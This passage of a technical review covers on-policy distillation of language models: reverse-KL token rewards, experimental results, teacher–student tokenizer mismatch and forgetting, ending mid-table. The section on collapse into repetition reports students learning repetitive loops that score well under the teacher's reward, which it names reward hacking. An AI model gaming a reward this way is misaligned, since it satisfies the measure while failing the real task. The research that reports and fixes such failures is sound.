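TESSY and Reverse Speculative Decoding adapt the teacher's text to the student, but the student still trains on prefixes it would not have written alone. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the whole trace, and the teacher computes the probability it would have given each token. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, and the updated student samples new traces for the next round.

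### A reward for every token

With P for the teacher's policy and Q for the student's, training pushes down the reverse KL,

KL(Q ‖ P) = E [ log Q(y) − log P(y) ]

where E is now the average over traces that the student writes. Like the SFT loss, this splits into one term per token. With its sign flipped, each term acts as a reward:

rₜ = log P(yₜ | cₜ) − log Q(yₜ | cₜ)

Suppose the student samples a token it gave a probability of 0.5. If the teacher gives that token 0.01, the reward is ln(0.01/0.5) = −3.91. If the teacher gives it 0.4, the reward is −0.22, and if the teacher gives it 0.8, the reward is 0.47. The average reward over all the tokens the student might sample at that point is minus the KL divergence, so it is never positive and is zero only when the two distributions match.

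To see why the log-ratio can serve as a reward, take a single position, where the divergence is the sum over every token v of Q(v)[log Q(v) − log P(v)]. Its gradient with respect to the student's weights has two parts:

Σ ∇Q(v) [log Q(v) − log P(v)] + Σ ∇Q(v)

The second sum is zero because the probabilities always add up to one. Since ∇Q(v) equals Q(v)∇log Q(v), the first sum is an average over tokens that the student samples:

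∇KL = − E [ r(v) ∇log Q(v) ]

This is the policy-gradient formula of reinforcement learning, which raises or lowers the log-probability of each sampled token in proportion to its reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics gives each trace one reward based on its final answer, which doesn't show where a wrong trace went wrong. On-policy distillation gives each token its own reward, so a trace of 5,000 tokens receives 5,000 rewards.

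Most implementations credit each token only with its own reward, whereas the exact gradient for a whole trace would also penalize it for later disagreements with the teacher that it leads to. Thinking Machines found no benefit from counting later rewards.

### Concentrating on some of the teacher's habits

SFT lowers the forward KL, which penalizes a student for missing anything the teacher writes, while reverse KL penalizes it for writing what the teacher would not. Suppose a teacher solves a kind of problem half the time by algebra and half by geometry, and rarely mixes the two. A small student cannot learn both methods cleanly.

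| | Algebra | Geometry | Muddle | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | – | – |
| Student that tries both | 35% | 35% | 30% | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| Student that sticks to algebra | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.59 | 0.63 |

Forward KL is lower for the student that muddles almost a third of its solutions, and reverse KL is lower for the one that stops using geometry. When a small student has to get answers right, the second outcome is usually better, though the solutions are somewhat less varied.

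Reverse KL can do little to raise the probability of tokens that the student never samples, because those tokens never receive a reward. Developers therefore usually start with SFT on a teacher's traces, which can give new tokens some probability, and then switch to on-policy distillation.

The method has two main sources, both from 2023. Agarwal and colleagues trained students on text the students had written and compared several divergences. Gu, Dong and colleagues used reverse KL on student-written text in *MiniLLM*. Both apply the idea behind DAgger, which is to ask the expert about situations the learner has reached.

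### The Thinking Machines experiments

The method became widely known in October 2025, when Thinking Machines set out to reproduce a result from the Qwen3 technical report. The Qwen team had taken an 8-billion-parameter student already trained on a teacher's traces and trained it further in two ways. A GPU hour is one hour of work by one graphics chip.

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU hours |
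|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's traces only | 55.0 | 55.6 | not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 traces by QwQ-32B, which brought it to 60% on AIME 2024. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation, with four attempts at each of about 77,000 prompts, then raised it to 70%. Extrapolating from its SFT results, the company estimated that SFT alone would need about 2 million prompts to reach 70%. On that estimate, on-policy distillation takes a ninth of the compute if the extra traces already exist, and about a thirtieth if a teacher still has to generate them. Nobody ran the longer SFT, and if its gains had stalled before 70%, as they might have, the reduction in compute would be larger. The compute figures also assume a 32-billion-parameter teacher, although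 the company used Qwen3-8B as the teacher because it worked slightly better.

A second experiment compares the method with reinforcement learning more directly. The company trained Qwen3-8B-Base by reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the result to teach a fresh copy of the base model. The copy matched its teacher in under ten steps, with an estimated 50 to 100 times less compute, though the teacher must first be trained by reinforcement learning. In a further test, the copy roughly matched the teacher after training on a single problem, which it attempted 5,120 times. The copy evidently learned a general way of working, since the problem was about a limit and contained very little other mathematics.

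On-policy distillation can also help restore abilities a model lost in fine-tuning. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of internal company documents and chat, which raised its score on questions about the documents from 18% to 36% but lowered its IFEval score from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation on ordinary chat prompts, with the original Qwen3-8B as teacher, brought IFEval back up to 83%, while the document score rose to 41%.

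### Whether the student gains new abilities

In all these experiments the student trains on its own prefixes, which it never does in SFT, so compounding error should do less harm. It is less clear whether the student can learn to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with two teachers of the same size. With one of them, JustRL-1.5B, the student's accuracy on three years of AIME problems rose from 20.9% to 37.1%, close to the teacher's 39.3%. But the trained student's advantage over the original shrank as both made more attempts at each problem. The researchers looked for problems that only the trained student had solved in 256 attempts, gave the original student 768 more attempts at those, and checked the solutions by hand. After this, no problem remained that only the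 trained student had solved.

This is good evidence that the gain came from making existing solutions more likely. The finding may not hold for other teachers, because other developers had trained both of these teachers with reinforcement learning, starting from the same model used as the student. A larger teacher with different training might add more.

### A teacher reading unfamiliar text

The drawback of student-written prefixes is that the teacher must score text unlike its own. Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this in *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here*. They had a 1.5-billion-parameter student begin AIME problems, cut its traces off at various lengths, and had a 32-billion-parameter teacher finish them. The longer the student's part, the less often the teacher reached the right answer, and the less probability it gave to its top choice for the next token.

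The falling success rate is weak evidence by itself, since a longer prefix is more likely to contain a fatal mistake. The confidence figures are better evidence, because the teacher stayed much more confident after its own prefixes than after the student's. Liu and colleagues estimate that the teacher's supervision was useful up to about 7,400 tokens into a trace before on-policy distillation and 7,000 after it. The change is small, but it means that training did not make the teacher's supervision useful later in the student's long traces.

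An unsure teacher gives a weak signal. If it spreads its probability evenly over five tokens, each has a log-probability of ln 0.2, so the rewards differ only through the student's own probabilities and contain no information about which token is right. Liu and colleagues argue that such a signal reinforces the student's existing habits. For a perfectly even teacher, the formula implies the reverse. A token to which the student gives 60% gets a reward of −1.10 and one at 10% gets +0.69, so training makes the student's probabilities more even.

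Where the student is uncertain, their remedy, Lookahead Group Reward, takes the student's eight most likely tokens and measures how confident the teacher would be immediately after each one. Tokens that leave the teacher more confident than the alternatives do earn an extra reward. The usual simplification leaves out a token's effect on what comes next, and this reward restores a little of it.

The table shows the 1.5-billion-parameter student's accuracy after training with different limits on trace length. Each accuracy is an average, calculated for this report, of the published results for AIME 2024, 2025 and 2026.

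| Longest trace in training | On-policy distillation | With lookahead |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 tokens | 36.4 | 33.9 |
| 9,000 tokens | 37.2 | 38.8 |
| 16,000 tokens | 37.4 | 38.6 |
| 39,000 tokens | 35.1 | 39.3 |

The middle column drops only about two points at 39,000 tokens, which could be chance with 90 problems and eight attempts at each. The growing gap between the columns is stronger evidence. Across six math and coding tests, lookahead added 1.6 points for this student and 2.6 for one with 7 billion parameters. But when Liu and colleagues made the extra reward ten times as strong, accuracy fell sharply because the student learned to repeat itself, which raises the teacher's confidence.

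### Collapse into repetition

The student can become repetitive even without the extra reward. Cui and colleagues reproduced a known failure by having Qwen3-4B teach Qwen3-1.7B-Base with no SFT beforehand. After training, 99.4% of the student's answers to AIME problems hit the limit of about 8,000 tokens, and 38% were severely repetitive. The teacher hit the limit in 2.1% of its answers, and none were severely repetitive. The student's accuracy still rose from 0.2% to 5.4%, and the training loss fell as smoothly as in the successful runs, so a developer watching only those two numbers would have missed the problem.

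Before any training, Cui and colleagues ranked the student's answers by their average reward from the teacher's probabilities. With JustRL-1.5B as the teacher, the top-ranked answers were shorter and more often correct. With Qwen3-4B as the teacher, they were overlong and repetitive, and training then made such answers more common. Reinforcement learning researchers call this reward hacking, where a model finds a way to score well that the reward's designers did not intend.

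A likely reason is that loops are easy to predict. Once a sentence has appeared several times, both models assign almost all their probability to its next repetition, so the log-ratio for each token is close to zero. A weak student that tries to solve the problem receives penalties on many tokens. Since the average reward can't exceed zero, a loop with almost no penalty scores better than trying to solve the problem.

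Thinking Machines had called reverse KL "unhackable" because a low value always means behaviour that has high probability under the teacher. That is true of the formula, but after a thousand tokens of the student's repetition, the teacher's probabilities are a poor guide to what it would write itself. Cui and colleagues found two remedies that worked. Excluding from training any answer that hit the length limit raised average accuracy by 3.08 points, and running SFT beforehand also reduced the collapse by giving the student better answers to start from.

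### Correcting errors or continuing them

An ordinary wrong step raises a similar difficulty. In an example from Thinking Machines, a student treats a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as plain arithmetic. The teacher's probabilities penalize the tokens that begin the misguided phrases but not the wrong final answer, because that answer is predictable from the text before it.

Suppose a student writes "17 × 24 = 418", when the product is 408, and then adds 12 to get 430. The teacher gives the wrong digit a very low probability, so the student is penalized for that token. But 430 is the correct sum given 418, so a teacher that doesn't recheck the product will reward it. The later tokens therefore train the student to continue from the mistake without correcting it.

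Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting or Continuing?*, tested what happens when such passages dominate. From 8,000 problems, they picked about a thousand that Qwen3-1.7B solved at most 75% of the time, and trained it on 904 of these with Qwen3-4B as the teacher. Accuracy on AIME 2024 did not improve in any of three runs of the same standard setup. It changed by −6.7, −20.0 and 0.0 points, while the student's divergence from the teacher kept falling.

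The researchers also varied the direction of the KL and the part of the model they trained. All eight configurations they counted did worse than the untrained student (sign test, p = 0.0078). That p-value overstates the evidence because one of the eight used no teacher and another imitated reference solutions. The five matched configurations alone give p = 0.063. Those five also share a baseline and a single test of 30 problems. The untrained student scored between 40.0% and 46.7% when retested, so a lucky baseline run would make them all look worse.

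The same training code raised a smaller student from 43.6% to 48.2% on 1,319 school-level word problems, so a bug is unlikely, although the teacher and test were also different. Yang, Zhang and colleagues show convincingly that on-policy distillation can fail on hard problems while its own loss improves. Wrong prefixes may plausibly cause the failure, but nobody has yet trained the same student on correct and incorrect prefixes for the same problems.

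### Reverse KL on the teacher's text

The weak and misleading scores all come from having a teacher grade text it didn't write, but reverse KL doesn't require this. A developer can also compare the student's and teacher's distributions at prefixes from the teacher's traces. In *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026) proved that, in one important sense, the student need not lose anything when this is done.

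Their learner chooses among N candidate students after seeing T traces. With probability at least 1 − δ, the student it picks satisfies

KL(Q ‖ P) ≤ a · KL(Q* ‖ P) + b · log(N/δ) / T

where Q* is the best candidate. The factor a measures how much worse than the best candidate the choice may be even with unlimited data, and b measures how many traces the learner needs. When the teacher reveals its whole distribution at every token, both factors are of the order of a constant B, whether the student or the teacher wrote the traces. Up to a fixed multiple, no method can improve on that b in the worst case, or on that a without a worse b.

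For teacher-written traces, the rule that achieves this sums each candidate's reverse KL over every position in a trace, caps the total at 1, averages the capped totals over the traces, and selects the candidate with the lowest average. Without the cap, a good student that writes only algebra could be ruled out because it may differ greatly from the teacher on geometry prefixes, which it would never write.

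On-policy distillation does worse when the student gets only the teacher's probability for the token it sampled, which is all that Thinking Machines used. In the worst case, this multiplies the number of traces needed by a factor that can approach the size of the vocabulary. If the student samples "5" and the teacher gives it a probability of 1%, the student gets no information about how the other 99% is divided among the remaining tokens. A trace written by the teacher shows which tokens the teacher would choose. The usual recipe probably avoids much of this problem, since SFT has already trained the student on what the teacher tends to write.

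The guarantees rest on strong assumptions. They assume that the learner compares every student in a finite set of candidates, whereas real training adjusts billions of weights a little at a time. B limits how much rare traces with a huge divergence can dominate the average. If the learner sees only one teacher probability per token, B′ replaces B, and no candidate may be more than e^B′ times as likely as the teacher to write any trace. Both constants may grow with trace length. If a student may give any token up to twice the teacher's probability, B′ can be as high as about 3,500 for a trace of 5,000 tokens, and the bound is then too loose to be useful unless T is very large.

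The offline result also doesn't apply to ordinary SFT, which uses a different loss and needs no teacher probabilities. Liu, Wei and Zimmert ran no experiments, and they leave open whether an efficient algorithm can reach the same rate. They do show that the direction of the KL and which model writes the text are separate choices, though developers usually make them together.

### Traces that the teacher shortens

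Small reasoning models tend to ramble, and on-policy distillation can make this worse by training them on their own long traces. In *Reasoning Compression with Mixed-Policy Distillation* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the student writes a trace and the teacher rewrites it as a short summary, with instructions to add nothing new, so the summary follows the student's reasoning in the teacher's words. The student then trains to lower its reverse KL from the teacher at each prefix of the summary.

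The results below are for a Qwen3-1.7B student and a Qwen3-8B teacher on five tests of mathematics, coding and long documents. A problem counts as solved if any of four attempts is right.

| Training text | Solved | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 68.2 | 8,200 |
| Teacher's traces | 70.3 | 10,600 |
| Student's traces | 70.5 | 11,800 |
| Student's traces, shortened by the student | 70.5 | 7,900 |
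| Student's traces, shortened by the teacher | 71.3 | 6,100 |

The differences in problems solved are too small to rank the trained students, as two of the five tests have only 30 problems each. The reduction in length is much clearer, though smaller than one might expect. In a sample of 100 problems, the teacher's summaries were 93% shorter than the originals, while the trained student's answers became only about a quarter shorter. Perhaps this is because the teacher no longer has the instruction to be brief when it scores a summary, so its probabilities still favour its usual longer style.

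The method never checks whether a trace is correct. If the student's reasoning is wrong, a teacher that follows its instructions will summarize it neatly and leave out the hesitations that might have led the student to catch the error.

### Scores computed in advance

On-policy distillation normally keeps the teacher running throughout training, which requires many chips. *Lightning OPD* (Wu, Han and Cai, 2026) avoids this by computing the teacher's token probabilities only once. After SFT, the student writes one trace for each problem, and the teacher's probability for every token is saved. Training then uses these fixed traces and probabilities, and recomputes only the student's side of the log-ratio.

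With Qwen3-32B as the teacher and Qwen3-8B-Base as the student, this method took 30 GPU hours and the student scored 69.9% on AIME 2024. The standard method took 120 hours and the student scored 68.5%. As the student's weights change, the traces gradually stop matching what it would write, but Wu, Han and Cai observed that its distribution changed only modestly during this stage. They also proved that the two methods' gradients are identical at the start and differ only slightly while the student stays close to its starting point.

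The shortcut works well only if the teacher that scores the traces also wrote the SFT data. Even the standard method suffers from a mismatch, as these AIME 2024 scores for the 8-billion-parameter student show:

| Writer of the SFT traces | Scored by Qwen3-32B | Scored by QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 68.5 | 64.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 65.0 | 66.5 |

When QwQ-32B replaced Qwen3-32B as the scoring model, the standard method's results fell by 3.7 points and Lightning OPD's by 6.8. Thinking Machines' main experiment also had a mismatch between teachers, with SFT traces from QwQ-32B and scores from a Qwen3 model, so its 70% may understate what the method can do.

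The follow-up by the same researchers, *Lightning OPD 2.0* (Wu, Han and Cai, 2026), attributes much of the harm to style. A student that learned to write "Wait" from one teacher receives a small penalty at every "Wait" if the second teacher seldom uses the word, even where the reasoning is sound. Such penalties recur across unrelated problems, whereas the penalty for a wrong step depends on the problem. The new method therefore estimates the recurring part in two ways and subtracts the mean of the two estimates. The first is the average log-ratio for the same token in traces for other problems, and the second is the average log-ratio for tokens with similar surprisal at a similar point in a trace.

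If "Wait" usually has a log-ratio of −2.0 and here has −2.1, subtracting the usual value leaves only −0.1. If digits usually have a log-ratio near zero, a wrong digit at −3.9 keeps nearly all of its penalty. But recurring disagreements can be about substance as well as style. If a student habitually skips a check that the teacher always makes, the method may subtract a useful correction.

The researchers tested this correction on a 4-billion-parameter student whose SFT traces came from Qwen3-8B, with the stronger Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking as the scoring teacher. The student's average on three mathematics tests rose from 48.3 to 48.6 with the uncorrected scores and to 51.7 with the corrected ones. The correction added one point for a stronger 8-billion-parameter student. In the earlier Lightning OPD experiments, which used slightly different test settings, the 4-billion-parameter student had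 reached 55.4 when Qwen3-8B both wrote its SFT traces and scored its attempts. The correction therefore recovered less than half of the gain from using the weaker Qwen3-8B for both.

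## Teachers and students that split text into different tokens

On-policy distillation compares the probabilities that two models give to the same token, so both models need to have that token. A Qwen teacher and a Llama student often don't, because their tokenizers (which turn text into tokens) split the same sentence in different places.

Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. Building one starts with a large body of text split into single bytes, with each plain English letter taking one byte. A program finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens, adds the merged pair to the vocabulary as a new token, and repeats this many thousands of times. The tokenizer splits new text by applying the merges in the order it learned them, so the same text always gives the same tokens, called the standard split. Because the vocabulary still contains the smaller pieces, many other splits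 spell the same text. For example, "cat" might be one token, "c" and "at", or three single letters.

### One number, two prediction problems

Llama 3's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, while Qwen's keeps every digit separate. The number 123456 is therefore two tokens for Llama ("123" and "456") and six for Qwen. Llama's vocabulary also contains all the one- and two-digit numbers, so 24 different token sequences spell 123456, but the tokenizer produces only one of them.

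Suppose a trace contains "643 × 192 = 123456". After the equals sign, a Qwen student predicts one digit per pass through the network, and each prediction can use the digits already written. A Llama student has to pick "123" from a thousand three-digit tokens in a single pass, so it has to compute the first three digits before writing any of them.

Per-token measurements also depend on the tokenizer. If a student spreads its probability evenly over the possible values of an arbitrary six-digit number, each token has a surprisal of 2.3 nats when the number is split into single digits and 6.9 nats when it is split into groups of three. The total is 13.8 nats either way, but the perplexity is 10 in the first case and 1,000 in the second. A 1% probability cut-off like the one in Reverse Speculative Decoding, which requires a shared tokenizer anyway, would accept every digit and reject every group.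 Perplexities can safely be compared across several teachers for one student, because the same tokenizer splits all the candidates, but not between a Qwen student and a Llama student, whose tokenizers differ.

### Text, markers and probabilities

Ordinary SFT mostly avoids the tokenizer mismatch because the developer stores the teacher's trace as text, which the student's tokenizer then splits in its own standard way. DeepSeek trained its students on R1's traces like this. Some difficulty may remain, because a student whose tokens hold several digits has fewer forward passes in which to produce the result of a multiplication than a teacher that writes one digit at a time. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) gives two reasons why most reasoning distillation uses the teacher's text and not its probabilities: the tokenizers may not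 match, and companies often keep the probabilities private.

Reasoning models write special markers to open and close a trace, and a chat template adds others to show who is speaking. These markers need extra care because one that is a single token for one model may have no counterpart in another. Hugging Face's *Unlocking On-Policy Distillation for Any Model Family* (2025) points out that Qwen3's tokenizer is Qwen2.5's with four extra tokens, two of which open and close the reasoning. Qwen2.5's tokenizer splits each of those two markers into several tokens.

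*Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes how training can penalize a student for text that the teacher would have written too. A student might write the opening marker `<think>` as the tokens `<`, `think` and `>`, while the teacher's usual split starts with `<th`. The teacher then gives the lone `<` a low probability, and the student is penalized for it. Leaving such tokens out of the loss raised a Qwen2.5-7B student's average on five mathematics tests from 36.4 to 40.7. Most of that gain comes from AIME 2024, where the student solved eight problems instead of three, so I wouldn't put much weight on its size. The teacher's developers had started from the same Qwen model, so the problem can occur even when the teacher and student share an origin.

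If the teacher and student use different chat templates, their token streams don't line up even when their tokenizers are identical. *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that the training code then compares the wrong positions without raising an error. *SimpleOPD* (2026) avoids this by rebuilding the prompt in the teacher's template before the teacher scores anything.

### Adding up log-probabilities over shared spans

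The remaining problem is how to compare probabilities when the tokens differ. *SimCT* (2026) gives the example of a teacher that splits "happy" into "hap" and "py" and a student that splits it into "ha", "pp" and "y". None of these tokens match, but both splits end at the same character.

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier*, use such meeting points for on-policy distillation:

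1. The student writes a response, and the teacher's tokenizer splits the same text again.
2. A program takes one token from each split. Whichever side has covered less text gets its next token, until both sides end at the same character. That closes a span, and the next one begins.
3. Within each span, the program adds up the teacher's log-probabilities and, separately, the student's.
4. The teacher's sum minus the student's sum is the reward for the span.

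For "happy", the program starts with "hap" from the teacher and "ha" from the student. It extends the student's side to "happ", then the teacher's to "happy", then the student's to "happy", and closes the span because the two sides match. For 123456, it closes one span after the 3 and another after the 6.

The teacher's log-probabilities are added because the log-probability of "120" is the sum of those for "1", "2" given "1", and "0" given "12". In one of the paper's examples, a Qwen teacher gives these digits log-probabilities of −1.81, −1.26 and −4.04, or about −7.1 in total. The Llama student wrote "120" as one token with a log-probability of −9.21, so its reward is about 2.1. Comparing that token with only the teacher's "1" would have given 7.4.

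If a span contains several student tokens, the program has to divide the reward among them. Write T for the teacher's sum, S for the student's sum, and sᵢ for the student's log-probability of its i-th token. That token's reward is

rᵢ = (T/S − 1) sᵢ

and the rewards add up to T − S. In another example from the paper, T is −15.91 and the student's two tokens have log-probabilities of about −6.93 and −7.65, which gives rewards of −0.63 and −0.70. The less probable token takes the larger share. This is only a convention, since a single teacher probability can't reveal which of the two tokens was the worse choice.

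The sums are also slightly biased. If a vocabulary contains "World" as one token, a standard split containing the token "Worl" implies that the next letter is not "d". The same text can therefore give two models different information about what follows. Minixhofer, Vulić and Ponti (2025), in *Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching*, reduce this bias by multiplying a span's probability by the probability that a space or line break comes next. Phan, Khisti and Ullrich (2025), in *Cross-Tokenizer Likelihood Scoring Algorithms for Language Model Distillation*, give an exact and fast calculation for cases where one vocabulary is a subset of the other.

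### How well the methods work

An early method, Universal Logit Distillation (ULD), sorts each model's probabilities from highest to lowest and trains the student to match the teacher's sorted list, regardless of which token each probability belongs to. A student that gives 70% to "cat" where the teacher gives 70% to "7" therefore incurs no loss if the rest of the two lists match. ULD also pairs tokens by position, so one early difference in how the models split the text can shift every later pair.

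Approximate likelihood matching (ALM), the method of Minixhofer, Vulić and Ponti, compares the probabilities that the teacher and student assign to aligned spans of text. There are too many possible spans of several tokens to list, so ALM considers only two outcomes, the span that occurs and everything else. With a Llama-based mathematics model as teacher, a Gemma2 student with 2 billion parameters averaged 53.3 on two mathematics tests after ALM combined with SFT and 51.7 after SFT alone, so the teacher's probabilities added little to what the student could learn from the text. Two older cross-tokenizer methods did worse than SFT alone.

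Hugging Face developed GOLD, which compares tokens directly if both vocabularies contain them and uses ULD's sorting for the rest. On Countdown, an arithmetic game, it raised the score of a one-billion-parameter Llama student from 1.6% to 42.4%. Sreenivas, Hanasoge and colleagues (2026) found in *X-Token* that GOLD can also do serious damage. Qwen's vocabulary lacks all 1,100 of Llama's two- and three-digit number tokens, so GOLD matches these by sorted position, and the loss term that compares shared tokens directly pushes their probability down.

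They trained the base version of that Llama model, which has had no instruction training, on general text with a Qwen teacher and tested it on GSM8K, which contains school-level word problems. The model solved 2.6% of the problems after training with GOLD and 10.3% after the same training with no teacher. Their method, X-Token, links each Llama number to the Qwen digits that spell it, and reached 15.5%. GOLD reached 16.5% when the teacher was Phi-4-mini, whose vocabulary includes Llama's multi-digit numbers. The Countdown result shows that GOLD doesn't always fail with a Qwen teacher and a Llama student, but a loss that mishandles numbers is clearly a bad choice for mathematics.

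The span method of Niu and colleagues raised the average score of a Llama-3.1-8B student on six tests from 35.1 to 40.7, while ALM reached only 35.7. The student had already trained on 400,000 traces. ALM trained on fixed text and the span method on text the student wrote, so the gap between them is weaker evidence about alignment than it seems.

It is unclear whether the mismatched spans are worth using. *SimCT* adds them to the tokens that both vocabularies share, and its students scored 1.1 to 3.0 points higher than students trained on the shared tokens alone. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) concluded the opposite in *Rethinking Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation*. The table gives their averages over mathematics and coding tests. Granite, in the table, is a family of models from IBM.

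| Method | Qwen teaching Llama | Granite teaching Phi | Granite teaching Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 27.0 | 36.6 | 29.6 |
| ULD | 29.1 | 38.6 | 27.1 |
| GOLD | 27.2 | 41.8 | 46.6 |
| SimCT | 31.6 | 41.7 | 46.1 |
| One-to-one matches only | 32.9 | 42.5 | 47.4 |

The last row uses only positions where one student token and one teacher token cover exactly the same text. These positions include 86% to 97% of the student's tokens. The share was highest for Granite and Phi, whose vocabularies overlap by only 39%, so vocabulary overlap is a poor guide to how often two models split real text the same way. When Hou and colleagues added a loss on the remaining spans, the average fell by 0.3 to 1.2 points in all 18 settings.

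The two papers used different losses for the spans, so their results don't flatly contradict each other. Hou and colleagues squared the gap between the two log-probabilities, which lets a few very improbable spans dominate the loss. *SimCT* also skipped some positions as a safeguard, which its shared-token baseline didn't do, and part of its gain may come from that. Still, leaving a number without supervision seems to do less harm than supervising it wrongly. The one-to-one method rescales both distributions to the shared vocabulary, so unlike GOLD, it never directly lowers the probability of Llama's multi-digit tokens.

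In *Beyond Token Alignment*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) add up the probabilities of all the student tokens that could complete a piece of the teacher's text. They report gains with a trillion-parameter teacher and a 35-billion-parameter student.

### Reading text in unfamiliar pieces

A model may also receive a non-standard split directly, for example if it continues text that another model broke off mid-word. TESSY avoids this by dropping the last word of a span when the vocabularies differ. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, tested how much such splits matter by randomly cutting prompts into smaller tokens than usual. Across 20 benchmarks, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct kept 93.4% of its normal performance, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 87.7% and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct 73.1%. On GSM8K, Qwen's score fell from 87.3 to 81.2 and OLMo's from 73.9 to 50.8.

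Base models did far worse, writing garbled text with words like "haviin" when given a prompt split into single characters. The Llama base model could repeat an oddly split word correctly about 91% of the time, so it recognised the words, but it could not distinguish an odd split from a real misspelling. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a base model continues what looks like misspelt text with more misspellings, while an instruction-trained model has learned to answer fluently however the question is written.

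These tests changed only the prompt, and the models still wrote their answers in standard splits, so the tests don't show that a model can reason well in unfamiliar tokens. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) found that this robustness varies widely between languages, models and tasks.

For arithmetic, a non-standard split can be better than the standard one. Llama splits 1000000 into "100", "000" and "0", so its groups don't line up with thousands and millions. When Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits from the right instead, Llama's accuracy at adding and subtracting the same ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2% without further training.

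### Tokens or style?

No experiment covered here separates the effect of tokenization from that of style in reasoning distillation. Niu and colleagues found that on-policy distillation produced almost the same gain with a shared tokenizer (5.5 points) as without one (5.6), but the first student was a Qwen model that started at 52.6 and the second was a Llama model that started at 35.1. Hugging Face's Countdown scores fall as vocabulary overlap falls, from 65% for a Qwen student to 42% for Llama and 3% for Gemma, but those are also different students.

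Minixhofer, Vulić and Ponti replaced the tokenizer of Llama-3.2-3B with that of Qwen2 and trained the model to imitate the original. Its average over seven general tests fell from 59.3 to 58.6 with approximate likelihood matching (ALM), and to 55.7 with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Researchers could use the same technique to make two versions of one student that differ mainly in their tokenizers, then fine-tune both on the same traces.

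Fine-tuning can harm a student even without a tokenizer mismatch, since Qwen3-0.6B also got worse after fine-tuning on unfiltered traces from a teacher that shared its tokenizer.

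## Forgetting and brittleness after training on a teacher's traces

Fine-tuning a model on one subject often weakens it in others, which researchers call forgetting. In *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) trace much of it to "confident conflicts", positions where the student is almost sure of one token but the training text has another. In their example, the student would write "ball" where the text has "truncated icosahedron".

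Surprisal alone can't identify these positions, because a token can also be improbable when the student has no strong preference. Entropy tells the two cases apart. It is the average surprisal over the student's own predictions,

H = − [ Q(v₁) log Q(v₁) + Q(v₂) log Q(v₂) + … ]

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Entropy is near zero when one token has almost all the probability, and equals ln N when N tokens are equally likely.

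An SFT update pushes up the score of the token in the text and pushes down the score of every other token in proportion to that token's probability. The table calculates both effects for three hypothetical positions. Gradient length is the square root of the sum of the squared pushes.

| Position | Token in the text | Other tokens | Surprisal | Entropy | Gradient length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
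| Agreement | 99% | one at 1% | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Open choice | 1% | 33 at 3% each | 4.61 | 3.52 | 1.00 |
| Confident conflict | 1% | one at 99% | 4.61 | 0.06 | 1.40 |

The confident conflict gives the largest update, about 100 times that of agreement. But this update is only 40% larger than the one for an open choice with the same surprisal, and the difference can never exceed about 41%. Update size alone therefore seems unlikely to explain why conflicts are so much more harmful. It may matter more which tokens lose probability. At an open choice, each of 33 weak candidates loses a little, whereas in a conflict the loss falls on a single token that the student had learned to write almost every time.

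Diao and colleagues first tried excluding from the loss every token in the lowest 15% for both entropy and probability. This nearly eliminated forgetting on their tests. Their final method multiplies each token's loss by the student's entropy, scaled to between 0 and 1, instead of using a cut-off.

The comparison covered three models trained on 19,000 correct mathematics solutions by Qwen3-235B. Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored about the same in mathematics with the weighting (69.3) as without it (69.4). Its score on a Chinese test about what pronouns refer to fell from 85.2 to 74.5 after ordinary SFT, but only to 83.7 with the weighting. The weighting protected GLM4-9B less. That model's MMLU score fell from 70.2 to 57.3 after ordinary SFT and to 60.8 with the weighting, so confident conflicts probably don't explain most of its forgetting. Because all three models learned from the same teacher's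 solutions, the comparison can't show how much of the forgetting comes from training on another model's writing rather than from SFT in general.

### Blending the student with the teacher

*Learning What to Imitate* comes closer to that separation. It plots the entropy and probability of tokens in mathematics solutions by a teacher, Qwen3-8B, and a student, Qwen3-1.7B. Confident conflicts were common in the teacher's text and largely absent from the student's, though the plots don't give percentages. Some difference is inevitable, because a student that gives one token a 99% probability will write a different one at only one such position in a hundred, while a teacher may do so more often. Many of the conflicts involved spaces, line breaks, LaTeX symbols and short pieces of numbers, so at least part of the pressure to change the student's weights comes from layout.

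The method draws each token of the training text from a blend of the student's distribution Q and the teacher's distribution P. The student's entropy determines the teacher's weight α. One version, ConMix, uses the weighted average (1 − α)Q + αP. The other, GeoMix, multiplies Q^(1 − α) by P^α and rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to one. GeoMix favours tokens that have a high probability under both models.

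They calculate α by dividing the entropy of the student's 32 most likely tokens by ln 32 and, for text generated before training, taking the fourth root. In the confident conflict above, α is 0.36. If the teacher gives its token 90% and the student's most likely token the other 10%, ConMix produces the teacher's token 33% of the time and GeoMix 10%, so the conflict becomes rarer but still occurs.

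The table shows the results for Qwen3-1.7B. HellaSwag is a test of completing everyday descriptions.

| Training text | Six maths tests | Solved in any of 64 attempts | IFEval | MMLU | HellaSwag |
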